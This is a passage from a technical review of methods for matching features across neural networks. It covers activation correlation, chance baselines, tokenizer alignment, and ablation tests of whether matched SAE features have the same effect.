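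When Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement with far more candidates, the share of common neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. This is still far above chance, but the two models' closest neighbours rarely match when many good ones are available. Agreement stayed steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, as it would if the models shared broad categories but not finer distinctions. Two models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept scores of 0.35–0.62 in the larger collections. The result therefore challenges convergence between images and text much more than it challenges similarity between language models.

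They also found that, on images with long captions, agreement between image and language models was 83–92% as high as agreement between image models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as high when measured by RSA. Three broad patterns of variation accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. Two models can therefore have a high CKA score and still differ considerably in detail, so whole-layer scores can overstate similarity as well as understate it.

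*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is more favourable. After correcting scores for chance, it finds that image and language models still agree on which items are close, though not on exactly how close they are. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing ten nearest neighbours among about a thousand items is a coarse test, and that the remaining agreement is therefore the same broad agreement they found. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by listing every criterion of similarity they satisfy, instead of choosing one.

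Superposition could also explain the original trend. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may look more alike because they compress their features less, which would raise whole-layer scores even if the features stayed the same. Comparing SAE features across model sizes could help separate the two explanations. If models converge, larger ones should share more features, whereas reduced compression would only make the shared features easier to detect in the raw activations.

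## Correlating activations on shared data

Researchers can compare features from two models by checking whether they are active on the same inputs. Over the same million tokens, any feature produces a list of a million activations, whatever the model's width and the orientation of its axes, so lists from the two models can be compared directly. This method measures individual features, about which whole-layer scores give little information, and it doesn't need the alignment map required to compare directions across models.

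### From activations to matches

1. Run both models on the same text or images and record every feature's activation at every position.
2. Line up the positions, so that entry $i$ in each list refers to the same piece of the input.
3. For every feature $x$ in the first model and every feature $y$ in the second, calculate the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}},$$

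where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average activations.

4. For each feature in the first model, keep the feature in the second with the highest correlation as its match.

A correlation of 1 means that one list is a rescaled copy of the other, possibly with a constant added. Doubling all of a feature's activations doesn't change the correlation, which is useful because two SAEs rarely use the same scale. The correlation is also the cosine between the two centred lists, so the earlier results on chance cosines apply here, with the number of tokens in place of the number of dimensions.

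The main advantage is that researchers don't have to fit a map, so nothing can overfit at that stage. They also don't have to choose an inner product. Lan and colleagues used the same procedure to pair features, then compared how the features were arranged.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared 12 SAEs on one model with 24 on another. Each SAE had 24,576 features, which makes 174 billion feature pairs, and every batch of text updates the correlations for all of them. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, name this computational demand as an obstacle to studying larger models. It probably also explains why some studies use so little text.

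### Lining up tokens and image patches

Step 2 is trivial if both models split text into the same tokens, as the two models in Wang and colleagues' main comparison do. If they don't, "1989" may be a single token in one model but two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a greedy algorithm for this case. It moves through both token sequences together. If the next two tokens spell the same text, it pairs them. If not, it looks for a window of tokens in each sequence that spells the same text, and pairs the last token of each window. Here it would pair the first model's "1989" with the second model's "9" and discard the activations at "198".

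Discarding positions loses information about some features. A feature in the second model that responds to "198" as the start of a year would disappear from the comparison. The first model's "1989" feature would have to match a feature active at "9", where features for the digit itself may be active too. The algorithm relies on the last token's activation capturing the meaning of the whole window, which its designers describe only as a hope. Tokenizers usually agree on common words and differ on numbers, names and rare words, so the discarded positions probably affect mostly rarer features.

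Image models have a similar problem when their patch sizes differ. A model with 16-pixel patches divides a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid, while one with 14-pixel patches divides it into a 16 × 16 grid. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) resample both models' activations onto a common grid in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. Any such resampling blends neighbouring patches, which blurs the activations of features that respond to small details.

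Some models produce only one vector for a whole text, which removes the need to line up tokens. But the activations then show only that something occurs in a text, not where. Features for two different words that usually appear in the same articles could look almost identical.

### What one correlation hides

Suppose two features are either on or off, and each is active on 1,000 of a million tokens. If they are active together on 500 of them, their correlation is about 0.50. Now suppose the second feature is active on only 250 tokens, all of them among the first feature's 1,000. The correlation is again about 0.50. For rare on/off features, the formula reduces to approximately

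$$r \approx \frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_A n_B}},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the tokens on which each feature is active and $n_{AB}$ counts the tokens they share. The two results are $500/1000$ and $250/500$.

In the overlap case, each feature activates on many inputs where the other does not. In the containment case, the second feature could be a narrower version of the first, like the digits feature that splits off from a base64 feature in a larger SAE.

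Jaccard overlap is an alternative measure. It divides the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. It gives 0.33 for the overlap case and 0.25 for the containment case. The two measures can also disagree much more strongly:

| Relationship | Tokens for A | Tokens for B | Shared | Correlation | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial overlap | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
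| B inside A | 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One extreme token shared | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.0005 |
| Same tokens, different peaks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

In the third row, both features have an activation of 100 on the shared token and 1 on their other 999 tokens. That single token accounts for almost all of the correlation. This could happen at the start of a text, where language models often have unusually large activations. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the start-of-text marker.

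In the last row, both features are active on the same 1,000 tokens, usually at a strength of 1. Each reaches 10 on 100 of these tokens, but on a different 100 from the other feature. Wang and colleagues suggest that complex features often behave like this, responding to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. Two features for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83, while two with labels about books and other works had a correlation of only 0.36.

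Jaccard overlap ignores the strength of activations, and it requires a cutoff for "active" when activations are rarely exactly zero, as in most neurons. It also doesn't distinguish containment from partial overlap. If feature B is active on a quarter of feature A's tokens and nowhere else, the score is 0.25, but two features that are each active on 1,000 tokens and share 400 also score 0.25. Reporting the percentage of each feature's tokens that the other covers would be clearer. With partial overlap, both percentages are 40%. With containment, B covers 25% of A's tokens and A covers 100% of B's.

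All these measures should include tokens on which only one feature is active. *SharedSAE* (2026) keeps these tokens because they are real disagreements that would otherwise be hidden. In the containment example, comparing the features only on B's tokens would show perfect agreement.

### Neurons in separately trained networks

The method predates SAEs. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) applied it to four image classifiers with the same architecture, different random starting weights and almost equal accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). Li and colleagues correlated the activations of units in the same layer over a standard set of validation images and, in the convolutional layers, over every position in each image.

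The share of units with no match correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3.

Most units with strong matches had the same partner whether units were matched one-to-one or partners could be repeated. When the partners differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six units for faces where another uses five, so one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

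They also checked whether Pearson correlation missed nonlinear relationships. They repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's, whatever the form of the relationship. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same, so Pearson correlation seems adequate for strong matches.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2024. They compared neuron activations on 100 million tokens across five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different seeds. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four, searching across all layers.

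They also calculated a baseline by replacing the neurons in each layer of the other copies with random weighted sums of those neurons, which approximates a random rotation of the layer. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\Big(\max_j r_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar{r}_{ij}^{(m)}\Big),$$

where $r_{ij}^{(m)}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ in copy $m$, and $\bar{r}_{ij}^{(m)}$ is its correlation with random sum $j$. If a neuron's best correlations averaged 0.8 with real neurons and 0.2 with random sums, its excess correlation would be 0.6.

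Only 1,253 neurons, just over 1%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues called these neurons universal, though they acknowledged that no principled threshold exists. Most had clear interpretations. Some responded to a single word, to a comma in the previous position, or to places in Canada. Eighteen letters of the alphabet each had a dedicated neuron.

The rotated baseline is stricter than a test against chance. Random sums of a layer's neurons carry the same information as the neurons, so the baseline tests whether individual neurons are special units. The 1% figure therefore describes neurons rather than features, and superposition would lead us to expect it to be low.

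The newest large study, by Dravid and colleagues, covers language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion. They compared models from different families on about 10 million tokens or 50,000 images, and counted two neurons as shared only if each was the other's best match. The number of shared neurons grew with the total number raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have three to five times as many shared ones, a smaller fraction of the total.

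Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, so the matching rule alone does not explain the growth. But the rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's best match with a correlation of 0.3. These counts therefore can't be compared with counts of matches above a fixed threshold.

The results of Gurnee and colleagues only partly fit this trend. They found a higher share of universal neurons in GPT-2 small, at 4.16%. That is about 1,500 neurons, so the absolute number also fell as the model grew. Pythia-160m is about as large as GPT-2 small but had only 1.26%, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

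### Features of a transformer and a Mamba model

Wang and colleagues compared SAE features rather than neurons. They used Pythia-160m, a transformer, and the similarly sized Mamba-130m, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Both models had the same training data. The team trained an SAE on the residual stream after every layer, ran both models on a million tokens, and searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activations correlated most with those of each Pythia feature.

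The average best correlation was 0.681. More than 55% of Pythia features had a match above 0.7, and over a quarter had one above 0.95. Neurons matched much less closely, with an average of 0.291. Matches also tended to be at similar relative depths. For example, the best match for a feature in layer 5 of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to be near layer 10 of Mamba's 24.

Because SAEs on a single model also disagree, Wang and colleagues ran two more comparisons as references, each with fewer differences:

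| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE training only | 0.806 |
| SAE training and model seed | 0.725 |
| SAE training, model training and architecture | 0.681 |

Retraining the SAEs lowers the average from 1 to 0.806, which is about three-fifths of the total shortfall. A new model seed lowers it by another 0.081, and the change of architecture by only 0.044. This is good evidence that most of the apparent difference between the two models comes from something other than architecture.

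The figure of 0.044 is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the number of candidates and, even more, on the direction of the search. Mamba has twice as many layers as the second Pythia, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidates in Mamba and 295,000 in the second Pythia, which gives Mamba a slight advantage. When the team started from Mamba's features and looked for partners in Pythia, the average rose to 0.74, above the 0.71 for the same search from the second Pythia. They attribute this to Mamba having more layers of simple features, which match more easily. Between Pythia and a third architecture, RWKV, the average was 0.61 in one direction and 0.49 in the other.

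To remove the effect of simplicity, Wang and colleagues also subtracted the two scores for each Pythia feature separately. If $r_i^{\text{Mamba}}$ is feature $i$'s best correlation in Mamba and $r_i^{\text{seed}}$ its best correlation in the second Pythia, the architectural effect is

$$r_i^{\text{Mamba}} - r_i^{\text{seed}}.$$

The difference was within 0.05 of zero for over 60% of features, and between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90%. This comparison is fairer than one between averages, because both correlations are for the same feature, with the same complexity. Wang and colleagues conclude that features with a difference near zero are present in both architectures, but a small difference is evidence of a shared feature only if the correlations themselves are high. A feature with a best correlation of 0.15 in both models also has a difference of zero, yet it has no convincing match in either.

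The three comparisons ranked in the same order when the team changed the SAEs and the models. In the table's order, the averages were 0.726, 0.680 and 0.643 with TopK SAEs, and 0.878, 0.847 and 0.792 with models of 2.8 billion parameters.

Low correlations were harder to interpret. Features that GPT-4o rated as simpler generally had higher correlations. A low score could therefore mean that Mamba lacks the feature, or only that the feature is complex and its two versions respond most strongly to different examples. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture.

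### Partners found by chance

Matching each feature to the best of many candidates inflates its correlation score. Wang and colleagues estimated this inflation with a random SAE that had as many features as the Mamba SAE and the same number active at once. They repeated this 16 times and fitted a distribution to the averages. Its 99th percentile was 0.196, so matches near 0.2 are no better than chance. Features with a best correlation below about 0.2 were also mostly uninterpretable.

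If activations were dense and tokens independent, chance would produce much lower correlations. The earlier formula for cosines gives a best correlation of only 0.005 for a million tokens and 590,000 candidates. Most of the gap probably arises because random directions in a trained model's activations still respond to real patterns in text, and because SAE features are sparse, so a few shared tokens can produce a high correlation.

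Unrelated features can correlate strongly by chance when they are rare. Suppose a feature is active on just one of the million tokens, and each of 590,000 unrelated candidates is also active on one token, chosen at random. On average, 0.59 candidates will be active on the same token as the feature, so there is a 45% chance that at least one has a correlation of 1 with it. If every feature is active on two tokens, there is a 91% chance that at least one candidate has a correlation of 0.5 or more. At ten tokens each, the highest correlation that arises by chance is typically only 0.1.

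*SharedSAE* excludes features with fewer than ten activations from its search for best partners, which removes the worst cases. But real text is less favourable than this calculation assumes, because one article about an obscure town may supply all ten activations of a feature for the town's name, and dozens of features related to the article's subject will be active on the same few paragraphs.

Measuring a correlation precisely takes even more data. If two features truly share half their tokens, the share measured from 100 active tokens will usually fall between 40% and 60%. A feature active on one token in a million will be active about 100 times in 100 million tokens, the number Gurnee and colleagues used. It would be active about ten times in Dravid and colleagues' sample and about once in Wang and colleagues' sample. It would most likely never be active in Lan and colleagues' much smaller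 Gemma sample.

A useful chance baseline would keep each feature's activity pattern but break the connection between the models, for example by pairing one model's activations on each document with the other model's activations on a different document. Dravid and colleagues ran a similar control on trained networks by corrupting the alignment of the inputs, and the growth in matches disappeared. Researchers can also choose each feature's partner using one half of the text and calculate the correlation on the other half, where two features that coincided on a single token by luck are unlikely to coincide again.

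These precautions apply to dictionaries trained separately. When one dictionary is trained on several models at once, the training itself can make activations correlate.

### How the data change the matches

A correlation describes only the kinds of input in the sample, so adding more tokens of the same kinds does not show whether two features match on other input. Suppose one model has a feature for French and another has a feature for both French and Spanish. On a million tokens, 2,000 of them French and the rest English, the two features have a correlation of 1. Replacing 2,000 of the English tokens with Spanish ones lowers the correlation to 0.71.

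The same problem affects Olah and colleagues' example of detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies. Pictures of fur without dogs, or of dogs without visible fur, would distinguish the two detectors, but a random sample may contain few such pictures.

Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison on other text, including OpenWebText. The OpenWebText figures also appear in the first version of the study, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), which used that dataset for its main result.

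| Text | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia seeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.044 |
| Computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.037 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The ordering is the same on every dataset, which Wang and colleagues present as a sign of robustness. But the apparent effect of architecture is about twice as large on SlimPajama as on OpenWebText, and the average for Pythia and Mamba on computer code is higher than the average for two Pythia seeds on SlimPajama. Averages from studies that used different text are therefore not comparable. It is unclear whether the team changed only the text used for scoring or also the SAEs' training data, since a figure caption calls these collections "training datasets".

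Training data can change the matches. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on five collections of text, using vectors from two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Depending on which two SAEs from the same model were compared, 22–61% of features had a partner with a correlation of at least 0.7. Comparing decoder directions gave a similar range, 26–59%. Some of this disagreement is ordinary variation between SAE training runs, but the wide range suggests that the choice of text also matters.

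Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem. It assumes that a model has a fixed set of underlying features, and that an SAE too small to learn all of them gets close to the lowest possible reconstruction error. If a few further conditions hold, the SAE will recover every feature that is common enough in its training text compared with all the features it has no room for. Two SAEs should then share the features that are common in both training texts. In their experiments, features common in both were more likely to match. If the theorem describes real models, a feature without a match may have been too rare in one SAE's training text for that SAE to learn.

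Ordinary text can also miss inputs that a feature responds to. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested SAE features by inserting candidate tokens into short templates. For one feature, the 45 examples on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, consisted mostly of the word "the". None contained any of the 22 tokens that activated the feature in an initial scan of the vocabulary. Another feature responded strongly to the programming keyword "endforeach", which was absent from its examples. These cases show that a feature's common responses can be a poor guide to its rare ones. They don't show that a sample of a million tokens would have missed the same inputs, because such a sample is much larger than a list of examples.

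A high correlation can also hide such differences, because it comes mostly from common inputs. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons within a single model. One explanation they give is that the duplicates respond to the same common feature but to different rarer ones. The neurons' weights partly support this, since very few neurons were literal copies. Two neurons in different models could differ in the same way and still have a correlation of 0.95.

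Testing a match on new data gives some protection against matches that hold only on the original data. Dravid and colleagues took a shared neuron that responded to JavaScript in general text and used it to identify JavaScript functions in a separate dataset of code in several languages. It achieved an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.09 for a JavaScript neuron without a match in the other model. The result covers only one chosen neuron, but that neuron clearly still responded to JavaScript in different data.

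Two features could correlate perfectly on every possible input and still affect the output differently. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that make the model more likely to predict a year and others that make it less likely. The suppressing neurons are most active when the next token is a year. One neuron of each kind could therefore be active in many of the same places but have opposite effects on the prediction.

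## Testing whether matched features do the same thing

Comparing activations tests only part of functional equivalence. Two features must also have the same effect on what the model computes next, which is harder to measure because a feature's contribution passes through all the later layers before it reaches the output.

### Effects on the next token in two small transformers

A transformer with only one layer avoids most of this difficulty. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained two such models on the same data from different seeds, then trained SAEs on each model's 512 neurons. For each of the 4,096 features in one dictionary, it found the feature in the other model's dictionary whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for matched neurons.

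They then compared the features' effects. In a one-layer model, a feature changes the output scores almost in proportion to its activation, so a list of logit weights, one for each token in the vocabulary, describes its effect. Each weight is the amount by which the feature raises or lowers that token's score.

Matched features with similar activations often had different logit weights. A feature for Arabic script and its match had an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit weight correlation of only 0.23. Another two matched features are active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and predict the full stop that follows. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated.

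These pairs probably do much the same thing in practice. Both Arabic features clearly raise the scores of Arabic tokens, and the full stop is the only token with a high weight in both "pone" features. The remaining weights are small and look like noise, which Bricken and colleagues attribute to superposition with other features. A correlation over the whole vocabulary counts every token equally, so this noise can outweigh the few weights that matter. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, both features have a weight of 5 on the full stop, and all their other weights are unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected correlation is only 0.002, and the measured correlation could easily be negative by chance.

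To focus on the tokens that matter, Bricken and colleagues calculated attribution scores. The score of feature $i$ at token $t_j$ is its activation there multiplied by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next:

$$f_i(t_j)\, v_{i,\,t_{j+1}}.$$

Feature pairs with similar activations generally also had similar attribution scores. Bricken and colleagues concluded that activation correlation is a good proxy for both parts of functional equivalence in their one-layer models.

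Some of this agreement comes from how the scores are calculated. Each feature's activation is a factor in its score, so two features that are active on the same tokens will tend to have correlated scores as long as both usually help the prediction. The scores also include only effects on the token that came next. A more direct test would remove every feature at every token and compare the results, but Bricken and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation.

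### How activations and directions combine

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, derive a formula that connects effects to activations and directions. It applies to two SAEs trained at the same point in one model. Suppose the later layers act like a fixed matrix $J$, so that removing a feature with activation $h(x)$ and decoder direction $d$ changes the output by $-h(x)Jd$. The cosine between the effects of two features with directions $d$ and $d'$, taken over all inputs, is then

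$$\rho \cdot \cos(Jd, Jd').$$

Here $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' lists of activations. It is the Pearson correlation without subtracting the averages, and the two measures are nearly equal for features that are rarely active.

Since no cosine exceeds 1, the effects of two features can't be more alike than their activations. The decoder cosine gives no such guarantee, because it doesn't limit $\rho$. Suvorikova and colleagues construct SAEs that reconstruct every vector perfectly but contain two features with identical directions that are never active together. They also construct two features with perpendicular directions whose activations are always proportional. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAEs on a toy model, similarly warns that an SAE feature's decoder direction can match a true feature exactly even though the encoder never activates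 the SAE feature when the true one is present.

The formula compares $Jd$ with $Jd'$ rather than $d$ with $d'$, so the later layers can give two perpendicular directions the same effect or two similar directions different effects. The later layers also supply an inner product that reflects the model's behaviour, which is relevant to the earlier problem of choosing one for measuring angles.

The result still depends on which output researchers measure. For the "pone" features, $\rho$ is close to 1 but the logit weights differ, so their effects would count as different under the formula if the output is the list of all logits. If the output is the probability of the correct next token, their effects are probably almost the same. Researchers who claim that two features have the same effect should therefore say which output they measured.

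In a real network, $J$ also changes from input to input. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error this causes, but their experiments compare only activations, so they don't show how well the formula predicts effects in trained models.

### Removing a feature and its match

Li measured the effects directly in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which divide an image into patches and refine one vector per patch through 12 layers. For each of three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and sampled 128 features from each. One-to-one matching of decoder directions gave every sampled feature a partner in each of the other four SAEs, for a total of 2,560 pairs per combination.

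The test for one pair has four steps:

1. Run the encoder on an image up to the chosen layer.
2. Subtract the first feature's contribution, which is its activation times its decoder direction, from every vector in the layer. Run the remaining layers and record the change in the output, $\delta$.
3. Go back to the original vectors and subtract the match's contribution instead, using the activations that the second SAE computes. Record this change as $\delta'$.
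4. Repeat for all the test images and calculate the output error:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect. If removing the match changes nothing, the error is 1. If removing it changes the output in the right direction but by half the right amount, the error is 0.25. Li chose this bound before measuring the three settings.

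In the earlier invented example of two "French" features, removing feature A lowered the probability of the correct next word by 0.25, and removing feature B lowered it by 0.01. If that probability is the output, the error is $(0.25 - 0.01)^2 / 0.25^2 = 0.92$, and the pair fails this test despite an activation correlation of 0.99. The formula divides by the size of the first effect, so the error is 576 if B comes first, and a pair can pass in one order but fail in the other.

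A feature's effect may also vary with context, a problem that *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) raises for interventions on SAE features generally. Li's formula handles this fairly well because it compares the two effects on each image and squares the differences before adding them, so opposite disagreements on different images can't cancel. But images on which the feature has a large effect count much more than the rest.

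### How many matches pass

The share of pairs that passed varied widely:

| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Strong matches | Pairs that passed | Share of all 2,560 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% |

A strong match is a pair of features whose decoder and encoder cosine similarities both exceed 0.7, close to the standard Paulo and Belrose used.

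Almost no control pairs passed, which suggests that unrelated features almost never pass this test by luck. When the second SAE had random decoder directions, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. When it was trained on Gaussian vectors, which Li tried in two of the settings, one pair out of 5,120 passed. Li also kept the trained SAEs but gave each feature another feature's match. None of these 1,536 shuffled pairs passed in any setting, whereas 54, 230 and 356 of the 512 correctly matched pairs for the same features passed, depending on the setting. A harder control would pair each feature with its second-best match, to test whether only the best match passes or other similar features do too.

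A further check shows that a high decoder cosine does not guarantee that two features do the same thing. Li copied each SAE and reassigned its encoder directions among the features, leaving the decoder directions in place. Each feature then had a match in the copy with a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed the test.

No match with a cosine below 0.7 passed in any of the three settings, but many stronger matches also failed. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 strong matches (41%) failed, compared with 21% for SigLIP and 11% for layer 11 of DINOv2. Counting strong matches in layer 6 would suggest that 20% of features recur between seeds, but only 12% recur with the same effect.

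Li had developed the test on a fourth setting, layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. From there, changing the encoder made almost no difference, halving the dictionary raised the share to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. The effect of dictionary size agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries overlap more. The effect of depth is harder to interpret because the layer 6 SAEs had 552 features active on an average vector, compared with 223 for SigLIP and 76 for the smaller DINOv2 dictionaries. In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, TopK SAEs with more active features were also less stable. The low share in layer 6 could therefore come from the SAEs rather than the layer.

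Changing the bound altered the shares but not their order. In the table's order, the shares were 7%, 34% and 61% with a bound of 0.1, and 16%, 46% and 75% with a bound of 0.5. The results were similar when Li measured the output as the single vector that summarises the whole image, which an image classifier would use.

Some features passed much more reliably than others. Of the 640 features sampled in each of the three settings, 50, 211 and 368 passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. If every pair had the same independent chance of passing, we would expect about 0, 19 and 153. So most training runs seem to find the same core of features with reproducible effects. On most SAEs, these features also accounted for more of the layer's variance than random sets of the same size.

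Suvorikova and colleagues found a related pattern in three language models, GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and TinyStories-33M. They compared activations between SAEs trained with different seeds and measured each feature's energy, the average of its squared activation. The weakest features, which together held about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement, while the strongest, which together held half of the energy, accounted for only 16–29%. Counting every feature equally may therefore understate how much of the model's activity two dictionaries describe in the same way.

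### Replacing one feature with several

A feature might fail the test because the second SAE has split it into several. To check this, Li built two kinds of replacement from the second SAE's features and removed each in place of the match. The first uses greedy selection, which adds features one at a time, up to eight, each time choosing the one that brings their total contribution closest to the original feature's. The second uses ridge regression to fit a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second SAE's features.

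| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single match | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Greedy selection | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Ridge regression | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

The replacements added little, even though ridge regression could draw on thousands of features. They rarely helped where the match was weak. In layer 6, ridge regression produced a passing replacement for only 2 of the 2,048 weak matches, and greedy selection found no feature worth adding for 1,953 of the 2,048.

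This is good evidence that simple splitting does not explain most of the failures. If one feature had become two, each active on half of the original's inputs, greedy selection would have found both. But the two SAEs in each pair were the same size, and splitting is most common when one dictionary is larger.

The replacements can't rule out the other kind of group match, in which two dictionaries use rotated axes for the same plane. In the earlier example, where the rotation is 45°, the original feature along $(1, 0)$ contributes $(3, 0)$ to the vector $(3, 1)$, while the two rotated features contribute $(2, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$. Removing both rotated features therefore removes $(3, 1)$, including the part along the second axis. No fixed weights can avoid this on every input. If the two coordinates vary independently and by the same amount, and we again ignore the rule against negative activations,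 the best weights are one half each, which leave an error of 0.5 at that layer. Two dictionaries could therefore describe exactly the same plane and still fail the match and both replacements.

### What the layer error requires

Running the later layers for every pair is slow, so Li looked for a way to predict the outcome from the edited layer alone. The layer error is the same ratio as the output error, but it compares the two features' contributions before the later layers process them.

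For a single vector, the first feature contributes $z\,d$ and its match contributes $z'd'$, where $z$ and $z'$ are the activations and the directions have length 1. The squared distance between the contributions is

$$\lVert z'd' - z\,d \rVert^2 = z^2 + z'^2 - 2zz'c,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine. Adding this up over all the vectors and dividing by the total of $z^2$ gives

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

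As before, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of activations. The size ratio $r$ compares the overall strength of the two features' activations. It is the norm of the match's list divided by the norm of the first feature's list.

A pair with $c = \rho = 0.9$ and $r = 1$ has a layer error of $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.81 = 0.38$, so it fails the 0.25 threshold. A pair with $c = 0.96$, $\rho = 0.95$ and $r = 1$ has an error of 0.18 and passes. The error depends on the product of the two cosines, so modest shortfalls in direction and activation together produce a large error.

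The size ratio can help only a little. Li notes that, for given values of $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$. The next step is not in Li's study but follows directly. Substituting $r = c\rho$ into the formula gives the lowest error that any size ratio can achieve:

$$1 + (c\rho)^2 - 2(c\rho)^2 = 1 - (c\rho)^2.$$

This is at most 0.25 only when $c\rho$ is at least $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 cannot meet this condition, because its layer error is at least $1 - 0.49 = 0.51$ even if its activations match perfectly.

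This connects the angular tolerance to a statement about effects. The last column of this table assumes perfectly matched activations, so real features need to be closer still:

| Largest layer error allowed | Lowest $c\rho$ | Largest angle between decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 18° |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 30° |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 45° |

The usual tolerance of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a layer error of about 0.5. If the direction and activation cosines are equal, each has to reach 0.93 to reduce the error to 0.25. The matches that Lim and colleagues found between SAEs on Pythia-70m had an average decoder cosine of 0.79 and a median activation correlation of 0.90. A pair with both values would have a $c\rho$ of about 0.71 and a layer error of at least 0.49. By Li's standard, a typical match in that study would not be a functional match, at least at the edited layer.

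### When the layer and the output disagree

The limit of 0.87 applies to the layer error. It does not strictly apply to the output test, because later layers can shrink or enlarge the difference between two contributions, just as the matrix $J$ can change an angle.

In Li's experiments, they seldom changed the outcome. Li predicted that a pair would pass if its layer error was at most 0.25, and compared this with a cosine rule based on the thresholds given earlier, 0.96 for decoder directions and 0.71 for encoder directions. Each number in the first two rows is a count of wrong predictions out of 2,560:

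| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Layer error | 34 | 23 | 34 |
| Rank correlation of layer and output error | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

When Li split the test images into two halves, the output test gave different outcomes on the two halves for 28, 41 and 46 pairs. The layer error is therefore wrong about as often as the two halves differ. Li added the layer-error rule after seeing the first results, which is normally a reason for doubt, but it also beat the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features.

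Much of the layer error's success comes from activations. Setting $c$ to 1 makes the formula ignore decoder directions. With the threshold refitted, this version made 33, 54 and 37 wrong predictions on new images, compared with 42, 27 and 28 for the full formula. It was slightly better in layer 6 and worse in the other two settings. But Li had already used decoder directions to choose the pairs, so these results don't show that activations alone would find the right partners.

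The close agreement may also be partly due to how few layers came after the edit. An edit in layer 11 passes through only one more layer and a final normalisation step. An edit in layer 6 passes through six more layers, and the rank correlation there is lower. The early layers of a large language model are followed by dozens more, so the relation could be weaker for features in those layers.

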